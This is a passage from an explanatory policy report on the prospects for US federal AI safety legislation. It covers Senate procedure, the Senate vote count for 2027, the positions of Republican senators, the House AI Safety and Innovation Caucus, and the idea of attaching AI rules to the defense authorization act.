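The second and third explanations are close, and someone who puts more weight on the Senate talks than on Johnson's decisions could reasonably switch them. The lowest-ranked causes may still matter together. A small group can win in Sacramento with a moderate bill and a friendly majority, but in Washington it also needs votes from the other party and the president's signature.

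Senate procedure, the top explanation, is the least useful to advocates because they can do little about it. But Van Hollen endorsed a proposal by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, for faster floor action on bipartisan bills that have cleared committee. IBTimes UK reports that passage would take a two-thirds majority. The change would save time without reducing the number of votes needed, so it would help a bill like Cantwell-Young more than a disputed one like the FRONTIER Act.

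### The arithmetic for 2027

Democrats won Senate races in November in states including Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, but their 56 seats will leave them four short of the 60 votes needed for cloture. At least four Republicans have shown interest in some kind of AI law: Hawley wants mandatory testing, Kennedy a kill switch and Grassley whistleblower protection, while Cruz hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. But they have backed different bills, and the one Cruz helped negotiate would have overridden some state laws.

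If nearly all Democratic senators agreed, they could end the Senate's 60-vote requirement by a simple majority vote. They would gain little while Trump can veto the bills they pass, and a bill he was willing to sign would probably win the votes of four Republican senators anyway.

Owen Daniels of CSET, a Georgetown research center, suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That might win Trump's signature, but a bill confined to the framework could leave out most of what safety groups want, including mandatory tests.

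The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a possible source of Republican votes. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, leads it with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. The caucus will endorse bills, brief congressional offices, and bring in developers and experts after serious incidents, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the 26 founding members besides the co-chairs were Republicans, given the White House's position. Including Moran, the caucus started with eight Republicans, about a quarter of the roughly 31 House Republicans needed to override a veto.

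Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, but members of his caucus hold very different views. Greg Casar sponsored the ban on superintelligence and, according to MeriTalk, replied "Yes!" when a colleague demanded a pause in advanced AI development on the first day of the new Congress. Obernolte, another member, wants a national standard to replace some state rules.

Congressional leaders could instead put AI rules into a bill that Trump would find harder to reject, such as the defense authorization act. He vetoed that act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, but members of both parties wanted it enough to override him nine days later. They might not defy him over AI rules, and negotiators could drop those rules to avoid a veto.
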